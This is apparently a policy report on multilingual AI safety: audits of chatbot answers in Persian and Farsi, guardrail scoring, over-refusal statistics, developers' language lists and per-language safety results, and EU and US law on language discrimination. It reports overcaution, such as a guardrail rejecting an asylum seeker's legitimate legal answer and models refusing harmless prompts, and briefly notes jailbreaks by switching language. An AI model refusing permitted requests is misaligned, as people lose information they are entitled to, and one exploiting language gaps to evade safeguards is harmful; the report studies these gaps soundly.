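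The title of ADL's July announcement of the results, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), is stronger than the published examples support. Some of Grok's Persian answers warned that the puppet phrase could be offensive or carry antisemitic undertones. The researchers also give no count of good and bad answers, so readers can't calculate a safety gap. They read the Persian answers mostly in machine translation, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20. Translation can easily weaken a firm statement, so it may explain part of the difference in tone.

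ADL separates these differences in interpretation from differences in knowledge. "Jewlike" is a familiar insult in everyday Persian, and the researchers acknowledge that they applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. This cultural context does not explain the outdated answers. When asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini named the war and mentioned American casualties in its English answer, but its Persian answer described what American involvement might look like if a war broke out. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian answers had none.

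This second finding is more reliable, because a translation error couldn't explain 300 missing links or answers that treated a current war as hypothetical. ADL says the reason is unclear. The products may have searched the web more often for questions in English, which would explain both the missing links and the outdated information. If so, a test of the model alone would have missed the fault.

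The audit shows the answers a Persian speaker could have received in March 2026, but not how many people asked such questions, whether they believed the answers, or what they did next. The researchers wrote the prompts to represent a user who had already encountered conspiracy theories, and they deliberately included insults well known in Iran, so the results are weak evidence about typical conversations.

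### Asylum questions in Farsi

A second audit in Persian, also called Farsi, covered higher-stakes questions about asylum. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, published by Mozilla.ai, Pakzad and Nissani tested three models that are now old: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. They used 30 questions, in English and in Farsi, of the kind that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of migration, scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe). Three guardrails, programs that check a model's answers against a written policy, also evaluated the same answers.

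The table compares the human scores with those of one guardrail, FlowJudge, working from the English version of the policy:

| | Human, English | Human, Farsi | FlowJudge, English | FlowJudge, Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

The human evaluator scored all three models lower in Farsi than in English. FlowJudge scored GPT-4o and Mistral Small higher in Farsi, so a humanitarian organisation that relied on it would have concluded that Farsi speakers were getting the safer service. Because one person scored only 30 answers per language, the gaps of 0.2 to 0.3 points for Gemini and GPT-4o could be chance or personal judgement. Mistral Small's gap of 0.55 is more noticeable. On a simpler pass-or-fail scale, the evaluator failed at most three of each model's 30 answers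 in either language.

Another guardrail, Glider, often scored the same answers differently when the policy was written in Farsi instead of English, even though the policy's meaning was identical. The score changed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4 in 22 to 32 of 60 cases, depending on which model had written the answers. The researchers ran Glider only once, so some of the difference may be random, but a safeguard that unstable would be hard to use in either language.

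The mistakes themselves are at least as informative as the scores. In one case, an Iranian in Milan asks how many days they have to appeal a rejected asylum claim. The models gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and their Farsi and English answers were inconsistent. Someone who believes the longer figure when the shorter one is right could miss the deadline and lose the appeal. FlowJudge rated such an answer as factual, although it could not look up the law. Pakzad and Nissani also warn about advice to contact one's home embassy, which sounds helpful but could expose a political refugee to persecution or arrest. Both answers would pass a standard safety test built around weapons and crime.

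The researchers wrote the questions themselves and did not follow any asylum seekers, so the audit identifies plausible ways serious harm could happen without showing that anyone was harmed.

### Harm from too much caution

The same study gives an example of the opposite error. An asylum seeker writes in Farsi that the authorities in Croatia want access to their phone and social media accounts, asks whether they can resist, and mentions buying a new phone. A guardrail built on GPT-5-nano rejected the model's answer for describing ways to evade law enforcement. The researchers cite this as a case where the guardrail had difficulty distinguishing the user's question from the model's reply. The guardrail rejected seven of Mistral Small's 30 Farsi answers under the English policy and five under the Farsi policy, while the human rejected two. For the English answers, it rejected 11 under the English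 policy and three under the Farsi policy, while the human rejected none. If a service blocked every answer the guardrail rejected, some people would not get legal information they needed.

Automatic moderation can silence people in a similar way. Sabadin and colleagues cite research on tweets in African American English, which classifiers labelled offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. English has more training data than any other language, so more data alone does not solve the problem. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the training examples, who marked fewer tweets as offensive once they knew the likely dialect. Another study tested four moderation systems on slurs that members of a group used about themselves without hostility, and the systems classified most of these cases as hateful.

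A language community can suffer both from harmful content that moderation misses and from harmless content that it wrongly flags. Sabadin and colleagues cite AfriHate, a collection of labelled posts in 15 African languages, which reports documented cases in the Global South of absent moderation and of censorship by keyword. In their own tests, one moderation system wrongly flagged harmless messages and missed harmful ones most often in the same language.

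Counting only wrongful removals can be as misleading as counting only missed harm. A filter that never flags a Hausa post because it cannot process Hausa makes no wrongful removals, but it also lets every threat through. Human Rights Myanmar tracked only posts it considered hateful, so Facebook could have scored perfectly in its study by deleting everything in Burmese, including posts that documented the army's abuses. In 2018, BSR had listed the removal of such evidence as a risk.

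Wrongful removal is also harder for outsiders to observe than a failure to remove hateful posts, because a deleted post leaves little evidence. Chatbot refusals are even less visible. If a woman in Kano gets no answer about bleeding and stays at home, her doctor has no reason to connect any resulting harm with an AI system. Incident collections will therefore tend to contain more harm from bad answers than from missing ones, regardless of which is more common.

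### What people use instead

The evidence on substitution, or what people turn to when a feature is unavailable in their language, is mostly indirect, but it suggests that people will use a product even if it doesn't support their language. The clearest example is Myanmar, where Facebook had hundreds of thousands of users before it had a Burmese version. The Burmese version arrived in 2015, while internet access was expanding rapidly, so nobody can separate its effect on later growth from that of more people getting online.

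People may also avoid a service with safeguards even when one is available. Pakzad and Nissani say that displaced people ask ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sensitive questions that they hesitate to ask even a humanitarian chatbot. Pakzad and Nissani give no figures, and the preference could have many causes, such as fear that an aid organisation will share what it learns. If the pattern is common, people might ask a careful Hausa health assistant the easy questions and take the dangerous ones to a product with no Hausa safeguards.

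People who speak some English can also switch languages. The ADL audit suggests that this would have helped, since the same four chatbots gave fuller and more current answers in English. But the audit didn't test whether Persian speakers do this, and someone who reads only the Persian answer has no way of knowing that a better one exists. The remaining risk then falls mainly on people who don't know English.

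Misuse can also move to other platforms. Besides the Facebook posts, Human Rights Myanmar found 301 hateful posts on Telegram and 79 on TikTok. Calls for imminent physical violence appeared in 13% of the Telegram and TikTok posts, compared with 1% of the Facebook posts. Stricter moderation may have pushed the most violent users off Facebook, or Telegram and TikTok may attract different people. Human Rights Myanmar did not design the study to compare platforms, and its figures exclude the most dangerous posts, which it reported immediately.

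Some products have no close substitute. Many people in Myanmar used Facebook as their news source, marketplace, business directory and search engine. Withdrawing it in 2017 might have slowed the spread of hatred, but it would also have cut those people off from most of what they used the internet for. A health assistant in a city with clinics, radio programmes and other chatbots is much easier to replace, so evidence from one product doesn't automatically apply to another.

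### Measuring the benefit

None of the inquiries and audits described here compares people who were offered a feature in their language with similar people who were not, so they can't show whether releasing it or withholding it leads to less harm overall. They also don't measure benefit in a way that allows comparison with the harm. BSR's account of Facebook's advantages comes from interviews, and the audits scored answers without following anyone who used them. Launch figures don't measure benefit either. PROMPTS has reached millions of mothers in Kenya, but that doesn't show how many had a safer birth because of the service.

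A staged launch could measure how the service affects mothers' health. The Kano service can't enrol its target of 25,000 mothers on the first day. If the organisers drew lots for who starts now and who starts in a year, the two groups would be alike apart from the service, and a difference in their health could be attributed to it. The mothers who wait must remain free to use anything else they can find, as they would be if a developer withheld the feature. Asking them what they used would also supply the missing figures on substitution.

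The size of such a trial determines what it can detect. A common formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that experience the outcome. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service raises the share of mothers who attend a check-up after birth from 50% to 55%. The trial would need about 1,560 mothers in each group, which is well within reach.

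If bad advice raised the share of mothers who suffer a serious complication from 1% to 1.2%, the trial would need about 43,000 mothers in each group to detect this, more than the whole Kano programme. With 12,500 in each group, it would reliably detect only a rise to about 1.4% or more. If the organisers randomised clinics rather than individual mothers, to stop neighbours from sharing the service, they would need even more people, because patients of the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

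A trial of realistic size could show a clear benefit in check-ups and still miss 25 extra serious complications among the 12,500 mothers using the service. To find those complications, someone would have to read the Hausa conversations, pick out the dangerous answers and contact the women who received them.

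## What developers do: language lists, staged launches and warnings

Developers normally launch without a trial like this, and they release far more often than they withhold. In 2025 Yong and colleagues surveyed 24 leading models with published reports and found that 20 offered wide language support. The reports for only five described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it, and newer models have since replaced many of those in the survey. But a business choosing a model for a Hausa service at the time could rarely learn from the developer's report whether anyone had tried to make the model fail outside English.

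Meta has released its Llama models with a list of supported languages and a warning to businesses about the rest. Anthropic tests how its models respond to harmful requests in seven languages and publishes the combined result.

### Meta's language lists

Anyone can download and run Meta's Llama models. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 mainly on English text and doesn't expect them to perform as well in other languages.

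Meta was stricter with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Its model card (a document that describes a model and its limits), available through NVIDIA, lists eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta warns that the model may also produce text in languages other than those that "meet performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness". It strongly discourages businesses from using the model to converse in these other languages unless they first fine-tune it (train it further) and add controls around it. Without these steps, any use in unsupported languages is out of scope.

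The smallest Llama 3.1 model's poor MultiJail results in low-resource languages bear the warning out.

Meta suggests fine-tuning as a fix, but fine-tuning in a single language can weaken a model's safeguards. Meta also asks for system controls, which should help, but it sets no test in the card that the adapted model must pass. It leaves the business responsible for ensuring that any use in another language is safe.

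### A threshold without a number

The card doesn't specify the thresholds, the tests used or the languages that failed. It breaks down scores by language only for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each of the model's three sizes, which are given in billions of parameters.

| Language | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
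| English | 69.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Spanish | 62.5 | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| Hindi | 50.9 | 74.5 | 80.3 |
| Thai | 50.3 | 73.0 | 78.2 |

The smallest model answered about half of the Thai questions correctly, 19 points below its English score. The largest model scored 9 points lower in Thai than in English. Meta nevertheless supports the same eight languages in all three sizes.

These scores limit what the helpfulness threshold could have been. If Meta required a minimum MMLU score, it can't have been higher than 50.3%, because the smallest model qualified in Thai with that score. If it required a score within a set distance of the English score, that distance was at least 19 points. Meta may also have measured helpfulness in some other way, or set a different threshold for each model size.

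The safety threshold is even harder to reconstruct. The card describes red-teaming by multilingual content specialists and child-safety sessions that covered the additional languages, but it gives no safety score for any language. A business therefore can't tell by how much Thai passed, or whether Hausa is missing from the list because the model did badly in it or because nobody at Meta checked. The business should expect serious problems if the model did badly, but it has no information either way if nobody checked.

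For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta extended the list to 12 languages by adding Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The model card in Microsoft's model catalogue again puts other languages out of scope. However, Meta dropped the mention of thresholds from the card's language clauses and reported multilingual results as averages rather than by language.

The Llama 4 card also includes a sample system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives the model. The sample lists the 12 languages and then includes an instruction to respond in whatever language the user speaks, unless the user asks otherwise. It has no instruction to decline or give a warning when that language is not on the list. If the Kano service copied the sample, it would be instructing the model to answer in Hausa, which the same card puts out of scope.

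Elsewhere in the card, Meta reports how well Llama 4 translates between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, after being given half or all of a book about the language. Meta uses the test to show how much text the model can process at once, but the test also shows that a model's ability to produce a language has little to do with whether its developer supports that language.

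Meta has described the languages in the training data for its newer Muse models. *Muse Glimmer 30B* advertises data from more than 100 languages, and Meta (2026), a summary of the training data for Muse Spark, mentions only "Multiple languages and geographies, including EU official languages". A business cannot learn from either description which languages Meta supports. The number of training languages is a poor guide to support, since Llama 4 had about 17 training languages for every supported one. The FAQ gives the number of supported languages for each Llama model from 3.1 onwards, but not for Muse.

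### Warnings that stop at the deployer

Meta addresses its language warnings to deployers but can do little to check whether they follow the advice. Meta explains in the FAQ that it can't see the inputs or outputs of a Llama model run by someone else unless they share them. Thousands of people could therefore be using Llama in Hausa without Meta seeing their conversations, whereas a developer that runs its own model can at least look for dangerous answers in that language.

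The companies that distribute models don't take on the job either. Microsoft states in its catalogue entry for Llama 4 that each provider validates and maintains its own models. NVIDIA notes that it neither owns nor developed Llama 3.1, and tells businesses to work with their own model team to ensure that the model meets their industry's requirements. If a clinic in Kano hires a contractor who gets Llama from one of these catalogues, the distributor refers the contractor to Meta for the model's safety, and Meta makes the contractor responsible for Hausa. The contractor may be the only one of the three with Hausa-speaking staff, but probably has the least experience of testing models. Whether these clauses also shift legal responsibility is a separate question.

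Meta does require deployers to pass on one notice. Anyone who offers a product based on Llama must prominently display the words "Built with Llama". According to the FAQ, the first few sentences of a product's "about" page would be prominent enough, but a footnote or the last page of a four-page article would not. The language clauses in the Llama cards contain no similar requirement. The woman in Kano could therefore learn from the product which model she was using, but not that its developer advises against using it in her language.

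A requirement to display the language warning would place very little burden on Meta. The warning would not solve the problems with labels discussed earlier, since a user might have no nurse to turn to, but a local health worker who saw it could at least ask the people running the service what testing they had done.

### Seven languages, one score

Anthropic runs its Claude models itself and sells access to them. In September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic tested the model with harmful requests from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It combined the results into a single harmless response rate, the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm the user asked for.

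The share of responses not counted as harmful was 94.67% through the API, which businesses use to build on the model, without a system prompt. It was 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, which adds a system prompt with safety instructions. The share counted as harmful therefore fell by about 90%, from 5.33% to 0.47%, while the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose only from zero to 0.34%.

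The 5.33% overstates the danger to users because Anthropic tested without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring, and graded strictly. In one scenario, the model declined to give an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. The graders flagged this kind of detail even in many responses that discouraged drug use. Many health workers would consider some of that advice useful.

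The difference between the two settings matters to deployers because a Hausa service built through the API doesn't come with the claude.ai prompt. Its developer has to write instructions and test whether they work in Hausa. The combined scores also don't show whether Anthropic's prompt helped equally in all seven languages. It might have removed nearly every failure in English but left more in Hindi.

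People can also use Claude in languages outside the seven. In a test described earlier, a Claude model answered harmful requests in Yoruba and Zulu. A score based on seven languages provides no direct evidence about other languages, and none of the seven is native to sub-Saharan Africa.

### What a combined score can hide

Anthropic has published separate results for each language before. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. An appendix to the model's system card lists results by language for it and two earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The table converts the appendix's harmless response rates into harmful response rates.

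| Language | Opus 4.6, harmful responses | Opus 4.6, harmless requests refused | Mythos Preview, harmful responses | Mythos Preview, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.63% | 0.39% | 2.36% | 0.03% |
| Arabic | 0.29% | 1.09% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.64% | 0.57% | 2.47% | 0.08% |
| French | 0.84% | 0.61% | 2.22% | 0.04% |
| Korean | 0.49% | 0.81% | 1.99% | 0.08% |
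| Russian | 0.80% | 0.40% | 2.03% | 0.05% |
| Hindi | 0.41% | 1.11% | 1.94% | 0.06% |

English was the least safe language for Opus 4.6 on this test. Speakers of Arabic and Hindi got fewer harmful responses, but the model refused their harmless requests almost three times as often as in English. One possible cause of both differences is that the model responds more cautiously when it is less certain what a request means. A single safety score would reflect only the harmful responses, so it would make the Hindi service look better than the English one.

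These differences are small. The largest gap in harmful responses was 1.34 points, between English and Arabic for Opus 4.6, so every language would have passed a parity rule that allowed a two-point gap. For Mythos Preview, the seven languages were within about half a point of each other. These results would have given Anthropic no reason to withhold either model in Arabic or Hindi.

The equivalent tables for Fable 5.1 give only combined rates, but these still limit how high the rate for any one language can be. In the April card, the plain average of the seven languages matches the combined rate for every model, so each language carried equal weight. If this was also true in September, the rate for a single language could be at most seven times the combined rate, which would happen if that language accounted for every harmful response.

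On claude.ai, even if all the harmful responses had been in one of the seven languages, that language's harmful response rate would have been about 3.3% (seven times 0.47%). Leaving aside sampling error, every language therefore had a harmless response rate of at least 96.7% and would have met a floor of 95%. Without the system prompt, the same calculation gives about 37% (seven times 5.33%), so one language could in principle have had a harmless response rate as low as 63%. In a less extreme case, six languages could have scored 97% and the seventh about 81%. The April results make such a gap unlikely, but the combined figure doesn't rule it out.

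The more languages a combined score covers, the less a low score in one of them affects it. Suppose Anthropic added Hausa to the claude.ai test and it scored 80%, while the other languages still averaged 99.53%. With eight languages in total, the combined rate would drop to 97.1%, and someone would probably investigate. With 100 languages, it would drop only to 99.3%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Reporting each language separately therefore matters more when a developer tests more languages.

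Combining different types of harm into one rate can also hide a weakness. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time in conversations about illegal and controlled substances, yet its overall harmless response rate was 97.84%. Readers know about this weakness only because Anthropic described it separately.

Sampling error is one good reason to report a combined figure. The margin of error on Fable 5.1's API result was 0.73 points for all seven languages together. For a single language, with a seventh of the prompts, it would be about 1.9 points if the results varied by similar amounts in each. Readers could then easily mistake chance for a real difference between languages. But the margin on the claude.ai result was only 0.08 points, and would be about 0.2 points for a single language, which is precise enough to be useful. Anthropic could also publish the less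 precise API figures for each language with their margins.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the harder versions of its harmful and harmless requests only in English. When it updated Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 in 2025, it ran a shortened set of safety tests, again only in English. Testing a minor update less thoroughly is understandable, but further training can change a model's behaviour in other languages without changing it in English, and English tests would miss that.

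Anthropic's shorter public summaries can leave out which languages were tested. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in an election test and refused 0.33% of the 300 legitimate ones. The summary doesn't name the languages of the requests. A Nigerian election official worried about false voting instructions in Hausa would need to know whether the test included Hausa before relying on the result.

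### Launching in stages

When developers withhold a product or model from some people, they often do so for reasons other than language. Mythos Preview, for example, performed almost equally well in all seven languages, but Anthropic did not release it to the general public in any of them.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 grants no rights to individuals living in the European Union or to companies with their main place of business there, although half of the model's 12 supported languages are European. A company in Zurich can use the model to build a German product, but one in Berlin can't. According to the FAQ, companies outside the EU may also sell products containing the model to customers inside it. The restriction can't be a response to how safe the model is in German, because it applies in Berlin but not in Zurich. Meta gives no reason for it in the licence or the FAQ, though its terms suggest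 a legal one.

A developer of downloadable models can also use its licence to forbid a use, rather than only advise against it. Meta can't physically stop someone in Berlin from running Llama 4, but it has refused them permission. It chose a milder approach for Hausa, allowing businesses to fine-tune the model for other languages if they comply with its licence and take responsibility for safety. That seems sensible, because a complete ban would have stopped Hausa-speaking developers from improving the model, and careless developers might have ignored it.

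Developers often release consumer products in a few languages at a time. Google released its Bard chatbot in English in March 2023, added Japanese and Korean in May, and offered more than 40 languages by July. Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in American English in October 2024 and added languages including French, Japanese and Portuguese in April 2025.

The order of launches doesn't show why some languages had to wait. A company might start with nearly the same languages whether it cared only about sales or only about safety, because the languages whose speakers spend the most also tend to have the most test data and qualified reviewers. Cost and quality of writing would also favour these languages. Law can delay a product too. Bard reached the EU late after Ireland's data protection regulator raised privacy questions, so people in Ireland had to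 wait even though the chatbot already worked in English.

To show that it left out a language for safety reasons, a company would have to say what it tested, which tests the feature failed in that language, and what results would allow a launch. Without this information, speakers of the language can't tell whether the company is fixing the feature or has no plans to offer it to them. They also can't challenge the decision by pointing out that the feature is already safe enough.

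Safeguards can also arrive in stages, sometimes long after the product. A staged launch protects people only if the safeguards reach a language by the time the feature does. In 2014 Facebook was popular in Myanmar but had a single Burmese-language reviewer. It translated its rules into Amharic only in 2020. Microsoft's Content Safety filter processes text in many languages, but Microsoft trained and tested it in eight.

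### Goals without launch rules

Some developers have adopted general goals that are relevant to languages. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, sets a goal of similar quality of service for identified demographic groups, including marginalised ones. Because the goal is similar quality, it is closer to a parity rule than to a safety floor. But a company may not have identified the speakers of a language as a demographic group. A feature can also be equally fluent in two languages but less safe in one of them.

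Cohere's research lab was more open about unfinished work when it released Aya 101, a downloadable model covering 101 languages, in 2024. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests but left wider red-teaming to the community, which it hoped the release would make possible. Speakers of a language are often best at finding a model's faults in it, and many of them could not have examined Aya 101 if the lab had kept it private. The drawback is that the public has the model before anyone has done this wider testing. If the community then finds a serious fault, the lab can't recall downloaded copies.

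In February 2026, AI developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories recognised the need to strengthen models' multilingual abilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. If they develop these evaluations, developers will have better evidence for launch decisions, but they will still need to decide what should happen when a model fails one.

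The Forum's own brief, published in July 2026, goes further and proposes three tiers of language coverage for tests of weapons and cyber risks. High-priority languages would get full coverage, and developers would choose them by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, available resources, and variety of scripts and language families. Additional languages would get basic coverage. Low-resource languages would get a safety floor and research money.

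Hausa could fit the first or the third tier. It has more than 100 million speakers, which favours full coverage, but little text and few trained graders, which favours the minimum. The Forum lists the criteria without ranking them, so two developers could both follow its advice yet treat Hausa very differently.

The third tier is also difficult to apply in practice. It is meant for languages that developers can't test in depth, but checking whether a language meets a floor takes as many prompts in Hausa as in French. As calculated earlier, distinguishing a score of 96% from a floor of 95% takes about 1,500 prompts. A developer that tests a low-resource language with only 100 can't show that the model meets the floor it promises. Developers could reduce the work by testing fewer types of harm in these languages and testing the most serious ones properly.

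The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception to the tiers for jailbreaks. It recommends broader language coverage for jailbreak tests than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can use any language.

The Forum also wants developers to measure how much a model helps someone with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what they could already do. That requires a separate baseline for each language. Someone who reads only Hausa would find much less technical material on the web than someone who reads English, so the same answer could be a greater help to them. The English baseline is the right one for an attacker who can use machine translation, because they already have access to the English material.

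Safety testing in more languages is difficult and expensive, however much a company values those languages. Qualified graders are scarce. Test prompts may contain dangerous details, and each added language exposes them to more translators and software that could leak them. Export controls can also restrict who may see the material. These obstacles explain slow progress on weapons tests in Hausa much better than they explain a lack of tests on fever, bleeding and common poisons, where the questions are not secret and a midwife can grade the answers.

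Independent testing could fill part of the gap, but it has so far focused on widely used languages. The Forum points to AILuminate, a test by the industry group MLCommons that covers 12 areas of harm in Chinese, English and French. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, which would still leave out indigenous African languages.

The Forum advises developers to report results separately by language, by type of harm and, where relevant, by dialect or script, rather than rely on a single combined score. It also recommends reporting how often graders disagreed. Anthropic's combined rates for Fable 5.1, published two months later, don't follow that pattern. However, the Forum wrote its advice for weapons and cyber tests, and Anthropic's figures cover a broader range of requests.

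One objection to publishing results by language is that they would show attackers which language to use. This is a serious concern for results about weapons, and a developer could reasonably delay publishing those until it had fixed the weakness. But an attacker with a translation program can try dozens of languages in an afternoon, while a small health organisation in Kano can't easily repeat a developer's tests. The objection hardly applies to ordinary health advice. A table showing that an assistant gives worse answers about fever in Hausa would do little for an attacker, but it would be very useful to people deciding whether to offer the assistant to patients.

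## What anti-discrimination and language law requires

Developers mostly decide for themselves which languages to support, what to test and when to launch, but the law limits some of these choices. Anti-discrimination laws prohibit businesses and public bodies from treating some people worse than others for certain reasons. Language laws require them to serve people in a particular language, or in one that they understand. The main EU and American laws don't set a safety score that a chatbot must reach in each language, so lawyers have to work out how more general duties apply to a launch.

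### The EU Charter and private companies

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on many grounds, including language. The main US federal law against discrimination in publicly funded services lists race, colour and national origin, but not language.

However, Article 51 limits the Charter to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, so it doesn't normally bind private companies. The EU's Court of Justice made an exception in the *Egenberger* case of 2018, when it let a job applicant rely on Article 21 against a Protestant church organisation. But that case was about religious discrimination in employment, which an EU directive already covered. No similar directive stops private businesses from discriminating by language.

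The nearest substitute is the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which binds public and private providers of services, including health care. It prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, including indirect discrimination. A neutral-looking practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the provider can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A clinic that leaves out a language spoken almost only by one ethnic group may therefore have to justify doing so. This gives providers a mild reason to release, but they could still defend withholding a version that gives dangerous advice, since protecting patients is a legitimate aim.

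### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act deals with safety more directly, and it applies to any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must give the businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A known safety problem in Maltese is a limitation, so this duty encourages a label for deployers, but it doesn't provide one for users. The duty also exempts open-source models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so it doesn't cover many of the small models with the largest safety gaps.

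Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially and reduce the risks they find. The Act does not specify languages for these tests. But a developer that tested only in English would miss jailbreaks that rely on translating the prompt into another language, and might struggle to show that it had assessed the risk properly.

The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as those that decide who qualifies for public health services or that triage emergency patients. Providers must use data that sufficiently represent the people the system is intended for and reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. These duties are closer to a minimum safety standard than to a requirement of equal safety across languages.

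None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Under the new dates given by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Those products include medical devices (National Law Review, 2026).

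Even then, a provider may be able to avoid the duty to use representative data by declaring that the system is not intended for Maltese speakers. The Act also requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and people in Malta can be expected to type in Maltese. But the provider can deal with that risk by blocking Maltese, so the Act still allows it to withhold the system in that language.

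The Omnibus may make safety gaps easier to find. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Companies have had a reason not to record a person's language, because it can reveal ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some figures by language. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report how many people moderate content in each official language of the member states, and how accurate their automated moderation is in each. A platform with no Estonian moderators can meet this reporting duty by stating that it has none. Estonian speakers would at least know about the lack of moderators, whereas Facebook users in Myanmar had no official figure to cite in 2014. The duty does not cover Arabic, although many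 EU residents speak it, or a clinic's chatbot, which doesn't host users' posts.

### A proposal for 24 languages

In 2024, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* proposed a reporting duty for AI models, based on a test of five models in all 24 official EU languages. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per language, translated with Google Translate, and used GPT-4o mini to grade the answers. They then checked whether the results depended on each language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.

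GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 were more likely to accept harmful prompts in languages with less text. The coefficients on the logarithm of a language's share of text were −0.15 and −0.19. If these are natural logarithms, a language with a tenth as much text had about 41% higher odds of a harmful answer from GPT-4o and 55% higher odds from Mistral. The researchers found no significant relationship for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B.

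None of the five models refused harmless prompts significantly more often in languages with less text, but over-refusal was a problem in every language. The results imply that Gemini refused nearly nine in ten of the harmless prompts whatever the language, although the prompts came from a set that models tend to refuse wrongly. Developers have since replaced all five models, and no native speakers checked the prompts or answers, so the study is more useful for its policy proposals than for its scores.

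It recommends that developers of models with systemic risk report how capable the model is in each of the 24 languages and how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks in every natural language. The wider scope for jailbreaks makes sense because an attacker can pick any language. But nobody can test thousands of languages, and the researchers note that mixtures of languages could make exhaustive testing infeasible. Because there is no agreed test, they don't propose a required score, but they expect that regulators could add one later.

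The reports would work as labels for deployers, regulators and well-informed users, and would matter most for the smallest languages. By the study's count, the low-resource official languages are the mother tongue of only 2.2 million people in the EU, about half a percent of the total, so an average weighted by speakers would hide even very poor results in those languages. The testing need not be expensive. The main runs cost $134.54, though paying native speakers to write prompts and grade answers would add much more.

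The legal argument for the proposal is weaker. The researchers suggest that failing to make models safe in every language could violate Article 21 of the Charter, but the Charter rarely binds private developers. It does bind the European Commission, so an advocate could argue, without showing that a developer has broken the Charter, that the Commission must consider language when it writes guidance under the AI Act.

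### Title VI after *Lau* and *Sandoval*

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to organisations that receive federal money, such as schools, state agencies and most hospitals. It prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in the programmes that receive the money. It does not apply to developers with no federal funding.

In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court held that San Francisco's schools violated Title VI by teaching about 1,800 students of Chinese ancestry in English without extra help to learn it. The Court reasoned that giving students the same teachers and textbooks was not equal treatment if they couldn't understand the lessons. By this reasoning, a public hospital could not meet its Title VI duty by giving everyone the same English chatbot.

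*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) removed most of that protection. Martha Sandoval had challenged Alabama's policy of giving driving tests only in English. Federal regulations prohibited disparate impact, where a policy harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. The Court held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the regulations. Federal agencies could still enforce them.

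The main agencies have now given up that power. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its regulations, and in July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Education (2026) did the same. LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, concludes that people with disparate-impact claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

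The practical loss may be smaller than it sounds, because enforcement was already rare. The Department of Justice made about 21,600 awards in four years, and it had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of its funding between the 2020 and 2024 financial years.

HHS and the Department of Justice still accept statistical disparities as evidence of intent, so a measured safety gap could support a claim but wouldn't be enough by itself. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A hospital that knowingly launches a weaker Hmong chatbot to save money is probably acting in spite of the harm. Title VI now gives a hospital without discriminatory motives little legal reason to release, withhold or label a chatbot in a particular language.

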